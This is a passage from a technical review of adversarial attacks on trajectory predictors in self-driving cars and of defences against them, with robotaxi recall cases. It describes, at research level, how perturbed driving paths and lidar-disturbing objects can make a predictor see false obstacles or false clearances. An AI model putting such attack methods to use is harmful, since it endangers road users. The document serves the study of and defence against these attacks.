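where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ for its training error. At each training step, a simulated attacker looks for the most damaging change $\delta$ to the past path $X$. The trainer then adjusts $\theta$ so that the model predicts the true future $Y$ better despite that change.

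Adversarial training works only if the simulated attack is strong, and strong attacks are harder to find for models that sample their outputs. AgentFormer draws random numbers from a normal distribution, whose mean and spread depend on the past path, and turns each draw into a possible future. The attack uses the gradient to find the direction in which a small change to the past path would raise the prediction error most. But each draw gives a different gradient, and a change that makes one predicted future less accurate may hardly affect the next. A model trained against such a weak attack can learn to resist it and still fail against a stronger one.

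Several of the researchers behind AdvDO addressed this in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* with a method called RobustTraj. During the attack, they replace the random draw with the mean $\mu$ of its distribution:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \big\lVert\,\mathcal{P}\big(X+\delta,\ \mu(X+\delta)\big)-Y\,\big\rVert^2 .$$

The same path now always gives the same forecast, so the gradient is consistent.

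A model trained on perturbed inputs may learn to ignore them. The RobustTraj paper demonstrates this with a network that saw the top-left quarter of a handwritten digit and had to draw the rest. After training with adversarial noise, the network drew much the same digit whichever quarter it saw. A trajectory predictor with this fault would make little use of a car's past motion. RobustTraj therefore also trains on unperturbed paths, penalises differences between the model's internal summaries of the unperturbed and perturbed paths, and adds realistic extra paths generated with a bicycle model of vehicle motion.

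The researchers measured each part's contribution on a smaller AgentFormer without a map. Under attacks bounded at 0.5 metres, ordinary training gave an ADE of 6.86 metres. Training with the deterministic attack alone lowered this to 3.88 metres, and the full method lowered it to 3.69. The other parts mainly restored accuracy in normal traffic, where the ADE was 2.05 metres after ordinary training, 2.61 after training with that attack alone and 2.14 with the full method.

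For the full AgentFormer, RobustTraj lowered the attacked ADE from 5.09 to 2.73 metres at the 0.5-metre bound, but raised the ADE on unaltered paths from 1.86 to 1.91 metres. These scores use the best of five predicted futures, so they do not measure how often the most probable one was wrong.

### Ten collisions that became none

The drop from ten collisions to none, mentioned earlier, comes from runs in which the two versions of AgentFormer supplied forecasts to an MPC planner that replanned in log-replay traffic. This is the most direct evidence so far that better forecasts can prevent these crashes.

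The attacker in these runs could move each position by up to 1 metre. At that bound, robust training reduced the attacked ADE on recorded data from 8.57 to 2.86 metres, which is the figure to compare with these runs, rather than the 46% improvement at 0.5 metres. The collisions stopped even though the robust model's error under attack was still about a metre higher than the standard model's error in normal traffic. This fits the earlier point that a forecast error changes the manoeuvre only when it is large enough to change which plan scores best.

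A weaker defence, which combined randomly perturbed training data with smoothed paths, lowered ADE under attack only to 6.62 metres. In one illustrated scene, the car still crashed with this defence but not with RobustTraj. A moderate improvement in the forecasts may therefore not prevent a crash, although one scene is weak evidence.

The result has serious gaps. The researchers do not report how many scenes they ran, so ten collisions could be a large share or a small one. They describe "10 cases where the AV collides", so they may have chosen these cases because the standard predictor failed in them. If so, the comparison favours any new predictor, because one that caused just as many crashes in other scenes would also do well on these ten. Even if the ten were a random sample of the scenes where the standard predictor fails, a predictor that still caused crashes in a quarter of those scenes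 would avoid all ten collisions about one time in 18. It is also unclear whether the attacker computed new paths against the robust model or reused the ones that had fooled the standard model.

According to the abstract, the method reduces both collisions and off-road driving, and the introduction reports a 100% reduction in serious accidents. The paper doesn't report how often the ego vehicle left the road, with or without the defence. The off-road rates in its appendix are for predicted paths. For AgentFormer under attack at 1 metre, that rate fell from 30% to 7% with the defence, while in normal traffic it stayed at 4%. The missing count matters because in the AdvDO replanning runs, an MPC planner left the road in 23 scenes and collided in only seven.

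### The price in ordinary driving

Cao and colleagues also tried adversarial training with their own drivable paths, which reduced accuracy in normal traffic much more. AgentFormer's ADE under attack fell from 3.39 to 2.54 metres, but its ADE in normal traffic rose from 1.83 to 2.38 metres. Its forecasts in normal traffic were therefore slightly less accurate, on average, than the standard model's forecasts under the older, weaker attack by Zhang and colleagues (2.34 metres).

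The off-road rate of the predicted paths changed in the same way. It fell from 10.4% to 8.9% under attack but rose from 4.7% to 8.1% in normal traffic. Some of these errors could become false clearances, because a forecast that wrongly places an oncoming car off the road makes the lane it will actually occupy look empty. Cao and colleagues did not run a planner with the robust model, so nobody knows whether the ego vehicle would crash more often in normal traffic or less often under attack.

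A simple calculation shows how different the two bargains are. If training adds $c$ metres of error in normal traffic and removes $g$ metres under attack, it lowers the overall average only when the share of predictions under attack exceeds

$$q=\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

| Training and attack | ADE in normal traffic | ADE under attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDO, its own attack | 1.83 → 2.38 m | 3.39 → 2.54 m | 39% |
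| RobustTraj, 0.5 m bound | 1.86 → 1.91 m | 5.09 → 2.73 m | 2% |
| RobustTraj, 1 m bound | 1.86 → 1.95 m | 8.57 → 2.86 m | 1.6% |
| RobustTraj, 1 m bound, older attack | 1.86 → 1.95 m | 3.34 → 2.21 m | 7% |

The last row is the fairest comparison with AdvDO. RobustTraj's main attack limits only how far positions can move, so a car might not be able to drive the resulting paths, whereas the older attack also limits speed and acceleration. RobustTraj still performs far better, but the paper does not test it against AdvDO's attack.

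Attackers do not control 39% of the traffic on any real road, and probably not 2% either. But the calculation treats every metre of error as equally harmful, and preventing a crash caused by an attack could justify a small loss of accuracy elsewhere. The nuPlan results of Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that an extra 5 to 9 centimetres of prediction error would hardly affect driving. The effect of AdvDO's extra 55 centimetres is unclear from those results.

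Training on realistic artificial paths can make a predictor more accurate. When Cao and colleagues used their method to generate ordinary deviations to the left, right, front and rear instead of attacks, AgentFormer's ADE in normal traffic fell from 1.83 to 1.69 metres. The large loss of accuracy therefore seems to come more from training on attacks than from using artificial paths.

A defence can also lower ADE without addressing the danger. The attack by Schumann and colleagues that hides a coming collision left ADE almost normal, so there was little error for this kind of training to remove.

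### Smoothing and detecting suspicious paths

Zhang and colleagues noticed that their altered paths changed acceleration unusually often, so they smoothed each path with a simple averaging filter, which removes some of the attacker's small adjustments. They assumed the attacker knew about the filter and allowed for it.

Three defenses based on path smoothing had different effects on prediction error in tests on Apolloscape. Smoothing every path at run time lowered the error by 13% under attack. It raised the error by 28% in normal traffic because the predictor had learned from unsmoothed paths. Retraining the predictor with smoothed and randomly perturbed paths worked better, lowering the error by 26% under attack and raising it by 11% in normal traffic. Smoothing only the paths that a detector flagged lowered the error by 12% under attack and raised it by 6% in normal traffic.

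The detector raises an alarm when a car's acceleration varies by more than a set amount. It caught 88% of the altered paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones, since ordinary drivers sometimes brake and accelerate abruptly. If one path in a thousand came from an attacker, the detector would raise 88 correct alarms and about 27,000 false ones per 100,000 paths, so only about one alarm in 300 would be real. With ten cars nearby, at least one false alarm would occur 96% of the time if the alarms were independent. An ego vehicle could not sensibly brake at every alarm, but it could respond mildly each time, for example by smoothing.

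An attacker could also avoid the detector by keeping the acceleration steady. RobustTraj argues that such defences weaken when the attacker adapts to them. In its tests at the 1-metre bound, detection with smoothing lowered AgentFormer's ADE under attack by only 11%, from 8.57 to 7.59 metres.

The only evidence of how the defences affect driving is the false lane-change example, in which retraining halved the required braking. Zhang and colleagues did not compare collision counts with and without any of their defences.

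### Certified limits on the error

Adversarial training and smoothing can fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. A certificate instead guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that no change below a certain size can break a defined property of the model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, computed certificates for pedestrian predictors with randomised smoothing. Their method works in three steps:

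1. Add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the past positions and run the predictor, typically 10,000 times.
2. Count how often the forecast is "safe", meaning that its ADE is below a chosen threshold, and calculate a cautious lower estimate $\underline{p}$ of that probability.
3. If $\underline{p}$ exceeds one half, certify every change up to the radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}),$$

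where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.4$ metres and $\underline{p}=0.9$, for example, the radius is 0.51 metres. The guarantee concerns the smoothed predictor, which combines the noisy runs, and within the radius a majority of those runs stay safe whatever the attacker does.

The certified radius limits the combined shift across the whole path, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. Moving each of eight past positions by 1 metre therefore counts as 2.83 metres. In one scene, the smoothed Trajectron++ had a certified radius of 0.73 metres, which allows each position to move by only about 26 centimetres if all eight move equally. This was the largest radius that could be certified with the noise level and 1,000 noisy runs used, so the model may tolerate larger shifts.

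The effect on accuracy varied by model. At the highest noise level, MemoNet's average displacement error (ADE) rose from 0.21 to 0.59 metres, while Trajectron++'s fell slightly, from 0.29 to 0.26. The researchers attribute such gains to a clustering step that removes stray forecasts.

The definition of "safe" is the main weakness for driving. On the dataset measured in metres, the main tests allowed an ADE of 2 metres over 4.8 seconds and counted only the best of 20 forecasts. If a forecast shows a pedestrian standing at the kerb, but the pedestrian walks into the road at 0.75 metres per second, the ADE is 1.95 metres. A certificate could therefore guarantee this forecast as safe, although the pedestrian ends up 3.6 metres into the road.

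The calculation also requires the pedestrian's true future path, so it can be used to evaluate a predictor on recorded data but not to provide warnings while a car is driving. The TrajRS experiments measured only prediction error and did not include a planner or simulated driving.

### Alarms that depend on the plan

A monitor can raise an alarm when a forecast fails, without changing the predictor. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) wanted alarms only for failures that harm the plan. For example, if another car is forecast to go straight, the monitor should raise an alarm if it turns into the ego vehicle's lane but not if it turns away, even though the forecast is equally wrong in both cases.

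At each planning cycle, the monitor takes $M$ sampled futures and calculates the planning cost of each one at each future moment. When that moment arrives, it recalculates the cost from the road users' observed positions. It raises an alarm if the observed cost is at least as high as all but $n$ of the predicted costs. This takes less than a tenth of a millisecond because the planner needs the sampled futures anyway.

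Farid and colleagues define a failure as an observed cost in the worst share $p$ of the predicted costs. They prove that the false-alarm rate is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i}.$$

With 20 samples, $p=0.1$ and $n=0$, the monitor reacts only when the outcome is at least as bad as every sampled future, and the bound on false alarms is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. The bound on missed failures is then 88%, because the two bounds always sum to 100%. The guarantee can therefore be strong for false alarms or for missed failures but not for both, although Farid and colleagues report that both rates were low in their experiments.

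Because the monitor is selective, it can miss attacks that create a false obstacle. The false obstacle makes the predicted cost too high, so the observed cost is lower than expected and may not trigger an alarm, even when the ego vehicle brakes or leaves the road unnecessarily. The monitor is better suited to false clearances, but only if the alarm comes in time. The hidden-collision attack by Schumann and colleagues fooled the predictor 1.2 seconds before a possible impact. With that much warning of a stationary obstacle, the car in the earlier braking example, travelling at 10 metres per second, would have to start braking within about 0.4 seconds.

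Farid and colleagues report that, with Trajectron++ on nuScenes and nuPlan, their monitor separated harmful failures from harmless ones better than the alternatives they tried. This result covers only detection and does not show how many crashes a car would avoid by acting on the alarms.

In *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) look for both kinds of harmful error, but only after the drive. They replace the forecasts with what the other road users did and measure how much better the best available plan would have been than the one the car followed. This difference, called regret, is close to the "extra cost" in the earlier comparison of metrics.

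Raw regret can be misleading when compared across situations. In one of their scenes, the ego vehicle expects a stopped truck to move off, changes lane and collides. In another, it swerves sharply to avoid traffic at a junction. The raw regrets are almost equal, at 11.4 and 11.7. They therefore convert each plan's reward into a probability, giving much higher probabilities to plans with much higher rewards, and compare those instead. The regrets become 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve.

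"Not All Errors Are Made Equal" measures regret, or how much a misprediction worsened the car's driving, in 96 simulated scenes with AgentFormer as the predictor and an MPC planner. Retraining the predictor on the 23% of the data with the highest regret worked about as well as retraining on all of it. Unlike the work on certificates, this paper measured how the car drove, but no attacker caused the mispredictions. Regret could also help select perturbed paths for adversarial training, since many of them raise the prediction error without changing the plan.

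### Separate tests of attacks and driving

A study may include both attacks and simulated driving without combining them. *MAVEN-T* (Duan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small predictor to imitate a larger one, then refined it in a simulator with rewards for safety, comfort and progress, but tested attacks on recorded motorway traffic from NGSIM. When the attacker could move positions by 0.2 metres, the small model's root mean square error (which gives large errors extra weight) rose from 1.50 to 1.78 metres, while the larger model's rose from 1.47 to 2.07.

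The driving test used another dataset, HighD, and no attack. The predictors guided an MPC planner through 10,000 runs of five seconds each.

| Predictor | Collisions | Off-road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, imitation only | 1.29% | 0.72% |
| Small model, refined with rewards | 0.75% | 0.48% |
| Larger model | 0.62% | 0.41% |

In ordinary traffic, the refinement lowered the number of runs with collisions by about 42%, from 129 to 75, which is too large a difference to be chance if the runs are independent. Duan and colleagues also credit the refinement with the small model's resistance to attacks, but their attack results leave out the small model without refinement, so the model's different design could be the reason. With refinement, the small model withstood the attacks better than the larger one. It collided slightly more often in ordinary traffic, in 75 runs against 62, but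 that difference could easily be chance.

Yadav and colleagues' closed-loop training also reduced collisions in ordinary traffic, by 35% on DeepScenario and 17% on Argoverse 2 at the highest replanning rates, but they did not test it against perturbed paths.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) applied adversarial training to two end-to-end planners, which turn sensor data into a plan within one network. The training scenes included a dangerous vehicle chosen to expose each planner's weaknesses. In closed-loop simulation, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. The dangerous vehicle actually threatened the car, so these results do not isolate the effect of a false forecast.

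A test in which the planner doesn't drive can favour the wrong defence. Extra training on adversarial scenes that targeted neither planner gave DiffusionDrive its best collision score when the researchers replayed adversarial traffic without letting it drive. When it did drive after the same training, its collision rate was 38.8%, slightly higher than with no extra training.

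## Whether the findings hold for newer driving models and real roads

The attackers in the simulator experiments had advantages that a real driver would lack. They knew the prediction model and the position of every nearby car, and in Cao and colleagues' work they also knew where those cars would go next. They followed the altered path exactly, and the predictor received that path from annotated data rather than from sensors.

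Missing knowledge is probably a smaller obstacle to an attack on a real road than imprecise driving. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, attacks based on forecasts of the surrounding traffic worked almost as well as attacks based on its true future, and part of an attack's effect carries over from one predictor to another. But at 10 metres per second, a driver who is a tenth of a second late is 1 metre behind the intended position, and these attacks were meant to move the car by at most 1 metre. The attack may still work, because a change of heading can mislead a predictor even if it comes slightly early or late. Researchers could test this fairly easily by adding random driving errors to the altered paths and measuring how much of the prediction error remains.

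### What a tracker does to an altered path

A real tracker smooths the positions it receives. In a simple version, it moves its estimate a share $g$ of the way towards each new measurement. If a car really has shifted to one side, then after $n$ updates the tracker has registered

$$1-(1-g)^n$$

of the shift. With $g=0.5$ and two updates per second, it registers half of the shift after half a second. With ten updates per second, it registers 97% in the same time. Smoothing therefore removes brief glitches, but it soon catches up with a car that has actually moved. This protects the predictor better against false data than against an attacker who drives the altered path.

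Trackers also add errors. Suppose a tracker records two positions half a second apart, each with an independent sideways error that has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The sideways speed calculated from them then has an error of about 0.28 metres per second, which becomes a position error of 1.7 metres after six seconds in a straight-line forecast. A predictor trained on such data has to become less sensitive to small shifts, which might make it harder to attack. Training on clean annotations does not require this, so the published attacks on nuScenes may overstate how vulnerable a production system is.

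### Disturbing the sensors instead

In *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (CVPR computer-vision conference, 2025), Yu, Han and colleagues raised two objections to attacks that rely on driving. Imprecise positioning and varying roads make it hard to follow a path computed in advance, and the effect is short-lived because forecasts made slightly earlier depend mostly on normal positions.

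The first objection is reasonable, although the paper's experiments do not measure how much driving errors would weaken an attack. The second is consistent with the Apolloscape results, in which attacks on a series of forecasts did less damage than attacks on one. But those attacks still raised the average displacement error by 142%, so short-lived attacks can still be harmful. Yu and colleagues also describe the earlier attacks as feeding false positions into the predictor, whereas the attackers in the 2022 studies actually drive the altered path.

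An attacker could instead target perception. Objects placed near a parked car disturb the ego vehicle's lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so the software estimates the parked car's position and heading incorrectly over several frames. The tracker then registers motion that never happened, and the predictor may forecast that the car is about to pull out. This creates a false obstacle without requiring anyone to drive precisely.

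This attack also has a different aim. It minimises the average distance between the parked car's predicted path and the ego vehicle's original plan, rather than maximising the forecast's error. This pushes the forecast in the direction most likely to affect the driving.

Yu and colleagues tested the attack on 50 nuScenes scenes, hand-picked to suit the scenario. They computed it against one predictor, then reused it unchanged against AgentFormer.

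| Condition | Distance from forecast to original plan | Change in the ego vehicle's plan | Scenes with an overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8.86 m | 0 m | 0% |
| Earlier attack on the latest frame only | 7.21 m | 1.19 m | 42% |
| New attack on several frames | 6.44 m | 2.39 m | 64% |
| AgentFormer, no attack | 11.08 m | 0 m | 0% |
| AgentFormer, earlier attack | 8.40 m | 1.44 m | 28% |
| AgentFormer, new attack | 7.70 m | 1.71 m | 26% |

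The collision rate in the paper's last column is the share of scenes in which the outlines of the two vehicles overlap at some future moment. No simulated car hit anything. The other car is parked beside the road, so the overlap is most likely between its predicted path and the ego vehicle's plan. If so, the 64% is better read as the share of scenes with a false obstacle. The change in the plan is the closest measure of a driving outcome, but an average of 2.39 metres could mean anything from gentle braking to an abrupt stop.

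The new attack's advantage in overlaps also disappeared on AgentFormer, where it produced 13 and the earlier attack produced 14. But it sustained the error better, causing overlaps in an average of 53% of scenes over four successive time steps, compared with 26% for the earlier attack. Sustained errors matter for a car that keeps replanning, although the ego vehicle's recorded motion never changed in response to its new plans.

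According to the abstract, the attack loses less than 25% of its strength under varying conditions, but this figure depends on the baseline. When the ego vehicle passed 1 metre from the expected position, the distance between forecast and plan rose from 6.44 to 7.48 metres, an increase of 16%. The distance without an attack was 8.86 metres, and compared with that baseline, the attack lost about 43% of its effect.

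These results weaken the argument that prediction attacks are impractical because nobody can drive precisely enough. They also mean that part of the problem lies outside the predictor. A second sensor could reveal the false motion by detecting that the parked car is still, but it would only confirm the path of a car that really moves.

### Where forecasts act inside end-to-end models

The 2022 planner experiments used separate programs for prediction and planning, whereas many recent systems, including UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, are end-to-end models. In these models, the forecasts that an attack could target have mostly moved inside the network. UniAD's planning module, for example, uses predictions of other road users' motion from another module. SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive also learn motion prediction alongside detection, mapping and planning, so what they learn about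 other cars' movements can shape the features they use for planning.

Some engineers take the forecasts back out and use them explicitly. In VAD's case, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, left the network unchanged and added a second stage that corrects its plan. For each nearby road user, this stage takes VAD's most probable forecast and surrounds the predicted car with an outer and an inner ellipse. In simplified form, the cost of coming too close is

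$$\sum_i \rho_i\sum_k\Big[w_{\text{out}}\,\phi\big(1-\eta_{i,k}^{\text{out}}\big)+w_{\text{in}}\,\phi\big(1-\eta_{i,k}^{\text{in}}\big)\Big].$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the forecast's probability, and $\eta_{i,k}$ is the ego vehicle's distance from road user $i$ at step $k$, scaled to equal 1 at the edge of the ellipse. The function $\phi$ is small outside the ellipse and rises inside it. The weights $w$ set the importance of each ellipse.

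The system then discards every candidate plan that comes too close to a predicted car and follows the best-scoring plan left. If none remains, it follows the centre of its route. This clearance test ignores the probability $\rho_i$ and treats the most probable forecast as certain, so a small change in the probabilities can reverse its result, as with the earlier planner that relied on a single future.

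Checking every plausible future would avoid this jump but leave more situations with no acceptable plan. When Hu and colleagues required clearance from all forecasts with a probability of at least 10%, the share of such situations rose from 11.2% to 22.6%.

The extra stage helped in ordinary simulated traffic. On the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, collisions fell from 117 to 97, even though the car had more opportunities to crash because it completed more of each route on average (71.5%, up from 55.7%). If completion is a fair measure of distance, collisions per kilometre fell by about 35%. The extra stage also includes new braking rules, so better use of the forecasts may explain only part of the improvement. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that any check based on a model's own predictions shares the weaknesses of those predictions.

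A direct test of the weakness would change only the internal forecasts and keep the images, detected objects and actual traffic the same. If the plan hardly changed, it would depend mostly on something else. A limited search found no such test on these four models. Ordinary benchmark scores cannot replace it, because earlier work cited by Hu and colleagues found that the ego vehicle's own state, such as its speed, largely explains displacement scores on recorded data. A planner can apparently score well while making little use of what other cars are about to do.

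### Collisions with a threat the car had detected

Researchers have tested end-to-end models more thoroughly by changing the traffic around them. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* tests SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes as realistic images and adds a car that is stationary, oncoming or approaching from the side. The ego vehicle follows its own plan, so it can crash.

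Before any extra training, DiffusionDrive crashed in about 7% of the runs with a stationary car, 57% of those with an oncoming car and half of those with a car coming from the side. It had detected the other car in 95.9% of the runs that ended in a collision, and SparseDrive had done so in 95.8%.

The researchers conclude that planning is the bottleneck. Their analysis supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because it only separates detection failures from everything that happens afterwards. If the network detected an oncoming car but wrongly predicted that it would stay in its lane, the resulting crash would count as a planning failure even though a bad prediction caused it. The analysis rules out missed detections as the main cause, but it doesn't show how much the network's internal predictions contributed.

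To produce training scenes, the researchers copied each model's planning layers and connected them to a small network that supplies the true positions of surrounding cars instead of images. This let them search for dangerous manoeuvres without producing new video at every step. For each manoeuvre, they looked for a path that would let the ego vehicle escape after a one-second reaction delay, and they rejected the 15% for which they found none. They then turned 50 scenes per model into video and trained the planning layers to follow the escape paths.

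The next table compares training on these scenes with three other kinds of extra training. The open-loop figures come from Challenger, a set of artificial videos in which another car drives dangerously. The tested model does not drive in these videos.

| Extra training | SparseDrive, open-loop | SparseDrive, closed-loop | DiffusionDrive, open-loop | DiffusionDrive, closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
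| None | 1.00% | 28.0% | 1.67% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from the ego vehicle's own errors | 0.94% | 23.8% | 0.86% | 34.7% |
| Scripted dangerous cars | 0.91% | 17.9% | 0.78% | 34.3% |
| Near misses aimed at neither model | 0.87% | 19.1% | 0.63% | 38.8% |
| Dangerous cars aimed at the model | 0.86% | 12.2% | 1.02% | 19.2% |

The researchers conclude that open-loop scores did not track closed-loop safety. This is clearly true of DiffusionDrive, whose open-loop and closed-loop collision rates have a correlation of about zero across its five versions. It is less clear for SparseDrive, whose two rates have a correlation of 0.92 and put its five versions in nearly the same order. However, SparseDrive's open-loop rates are so close together that their order could be partly luck.

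Displacement error was misleading for both models. Challenger compares each plan with a recorded path that passes the dangerous car without reacting to it, so a model that learns to keep its distance from that car gets a larger error. Of the five versions of SparseDrive, the one trained on scenes targeting SparseDrive had the largest displacement error but the fewest closed-loop collisions.

The improvement depended partly on matching the scenes to the model. When DiffusionDrive trained on the scenes aimed at SparseDrive, its collision rate fell only to 30.8%. Successful attacks against DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those against SparseDrive included more head-on approaches and sudden braking in front. These differences are a good reason not to apply the crash counts from the 2022 planners to newer models, and they make it harder for a company to rely on one standard set of attacks.

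Normal driving barely got worse, with collision rates on ordinary nuScenes scenes staying below 0.1% for both models. But oncoming cars were still the hardest threat to handle, as they were for the rule-based planner of Rempe and colleagues. The evidence is limited to two models and one closed-loop simulator, and DiffusionDrive's 19.2% is an average of three training runs that varied considerably.

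### Crashes that companies attributed to wrong predictions

The other cars in NeuroNCAP are designed to be dangerous, but wrong predictions can also lead to collisions in ordinary traffic. In at least four recall reports since 2022, manufacturers told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that a driverless car had mispredicted another vehicle and then crashed.

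Two cases involved something close to a false clearance. In one, described in Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), an articulated bus pulled out in front of a robotaxi in San Francisco. The software first detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and pull the rear with it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 miles per hour, according to Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls*. Claims Journal (2023) reported that nobody was hurt. The recall covered 300 vehicles.

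Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes the other case. In Phoenix in December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and caused no injuries. Waymo (2024) blamed the persistent mismatch between the directions of the tow truck and the pickup. NHTSA (2024) reported that 444 systems were recalled.

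These two crashes qualify the earlier finding that replanning helps. A new forecast can correct an old one only if something in the scene or the software has changed. The pickup stayed at the same odd angle, so the software could repeat its mistake at every cycle. The second collision also shows that cars running the same software can share a weakness. An attacker who found a reliable way to mislead one car might also mislead others.

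The remaining two cars reacted to predicted movements that did not happen. In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi was turning left across oncoming traffic when a car approached at about 40 miles per hour in a right-turn lane with a limit of 25. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn into the robotaxi's path, so the robotaxi braked hard in the middle of the junction. That left it in the way of the other car, which went straight on and struck its rear side. NBC San Diego reported minor injuries. The police found the speeding driver most at fault, and many human drivers would probably have made the same prediction as the software.

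The closest match to the simulated failures is an April 2025 crash in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a car that edged out of a driveway and then stopped. The robotaxi made an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane, and planned its path around that prediction. It slowed and steered right (Carrier Management, 2025), and the two vehicles collided. The robotaxi was empty, nobody was hurt, and Zoox recalled 270 vehicles. If the car came from the right, the prediction both put an obstacle in the lane ahead that wasn't there and showed free space where the car had stopped.

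Zoox found through simulation and analysis that the problem arose only above 40 miles per hour. That fits the earlier stopping-distance example. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 27 metres from 40 miles per hour. At the higher speed, it also travels another 9 metres during each half-second cycle with a wrong forecast.

Needless braking can also cause harm, even when human drivers rather than replayed cars surround the ego vehicle. NHTSA investigated hard braking by Zoox vehicles and determined that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists and pedestrians. In a recall filed in March 2025, Zoox said its software may have "reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". A wrong forecast is only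 one possible reason for such braking, so these collisions are weaker evidence about prediction than the four recalls.

The companies' explanations deserve some caution because they come from the companies' own investigations. The attack study by Cao and colleagues lacks a control run with a corrected forecast, but Cruise reported something similar. It concluded that its updated software, which predicts better in similar conditions, would have chosen a different path and avoided the 2022 crash. The report doesn't include the data an outsider would need to check this conclusion.

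The mistakes in these reports arose from a hidden section of a bus, a badly towed pickup, a speeding driver and a driver who hesitated, not from attacks such as tiny changes calculated to fool a model. Nobody needed access to the software to trigger them. But such situations are much harder to produce on demand than to find by accident, and each company changed its software soon afterwards.

The recalls also don't give a rate comparable to the simulator results. Cruise counted one crash of the 2022 type in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. Because this is a single event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 22,000. Both rates are for traffic in which nobody was trying to cause a crash, whereas an attacker could wait for a suitable junction and try repeatedly.

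More recent recalls mostly concern problems other than misprediction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that started moving again beside stopped school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers flooded lanes, its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers motorway construction zones, and Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers heavy smoke. A non-exhaustive search found no misprediction recall more recent than the one over the Las Vegas crash. Prediction may have improved since then, but recalls are a poor measure of this, because a wrong forecast that ends in a near miss may never lead to a recall.
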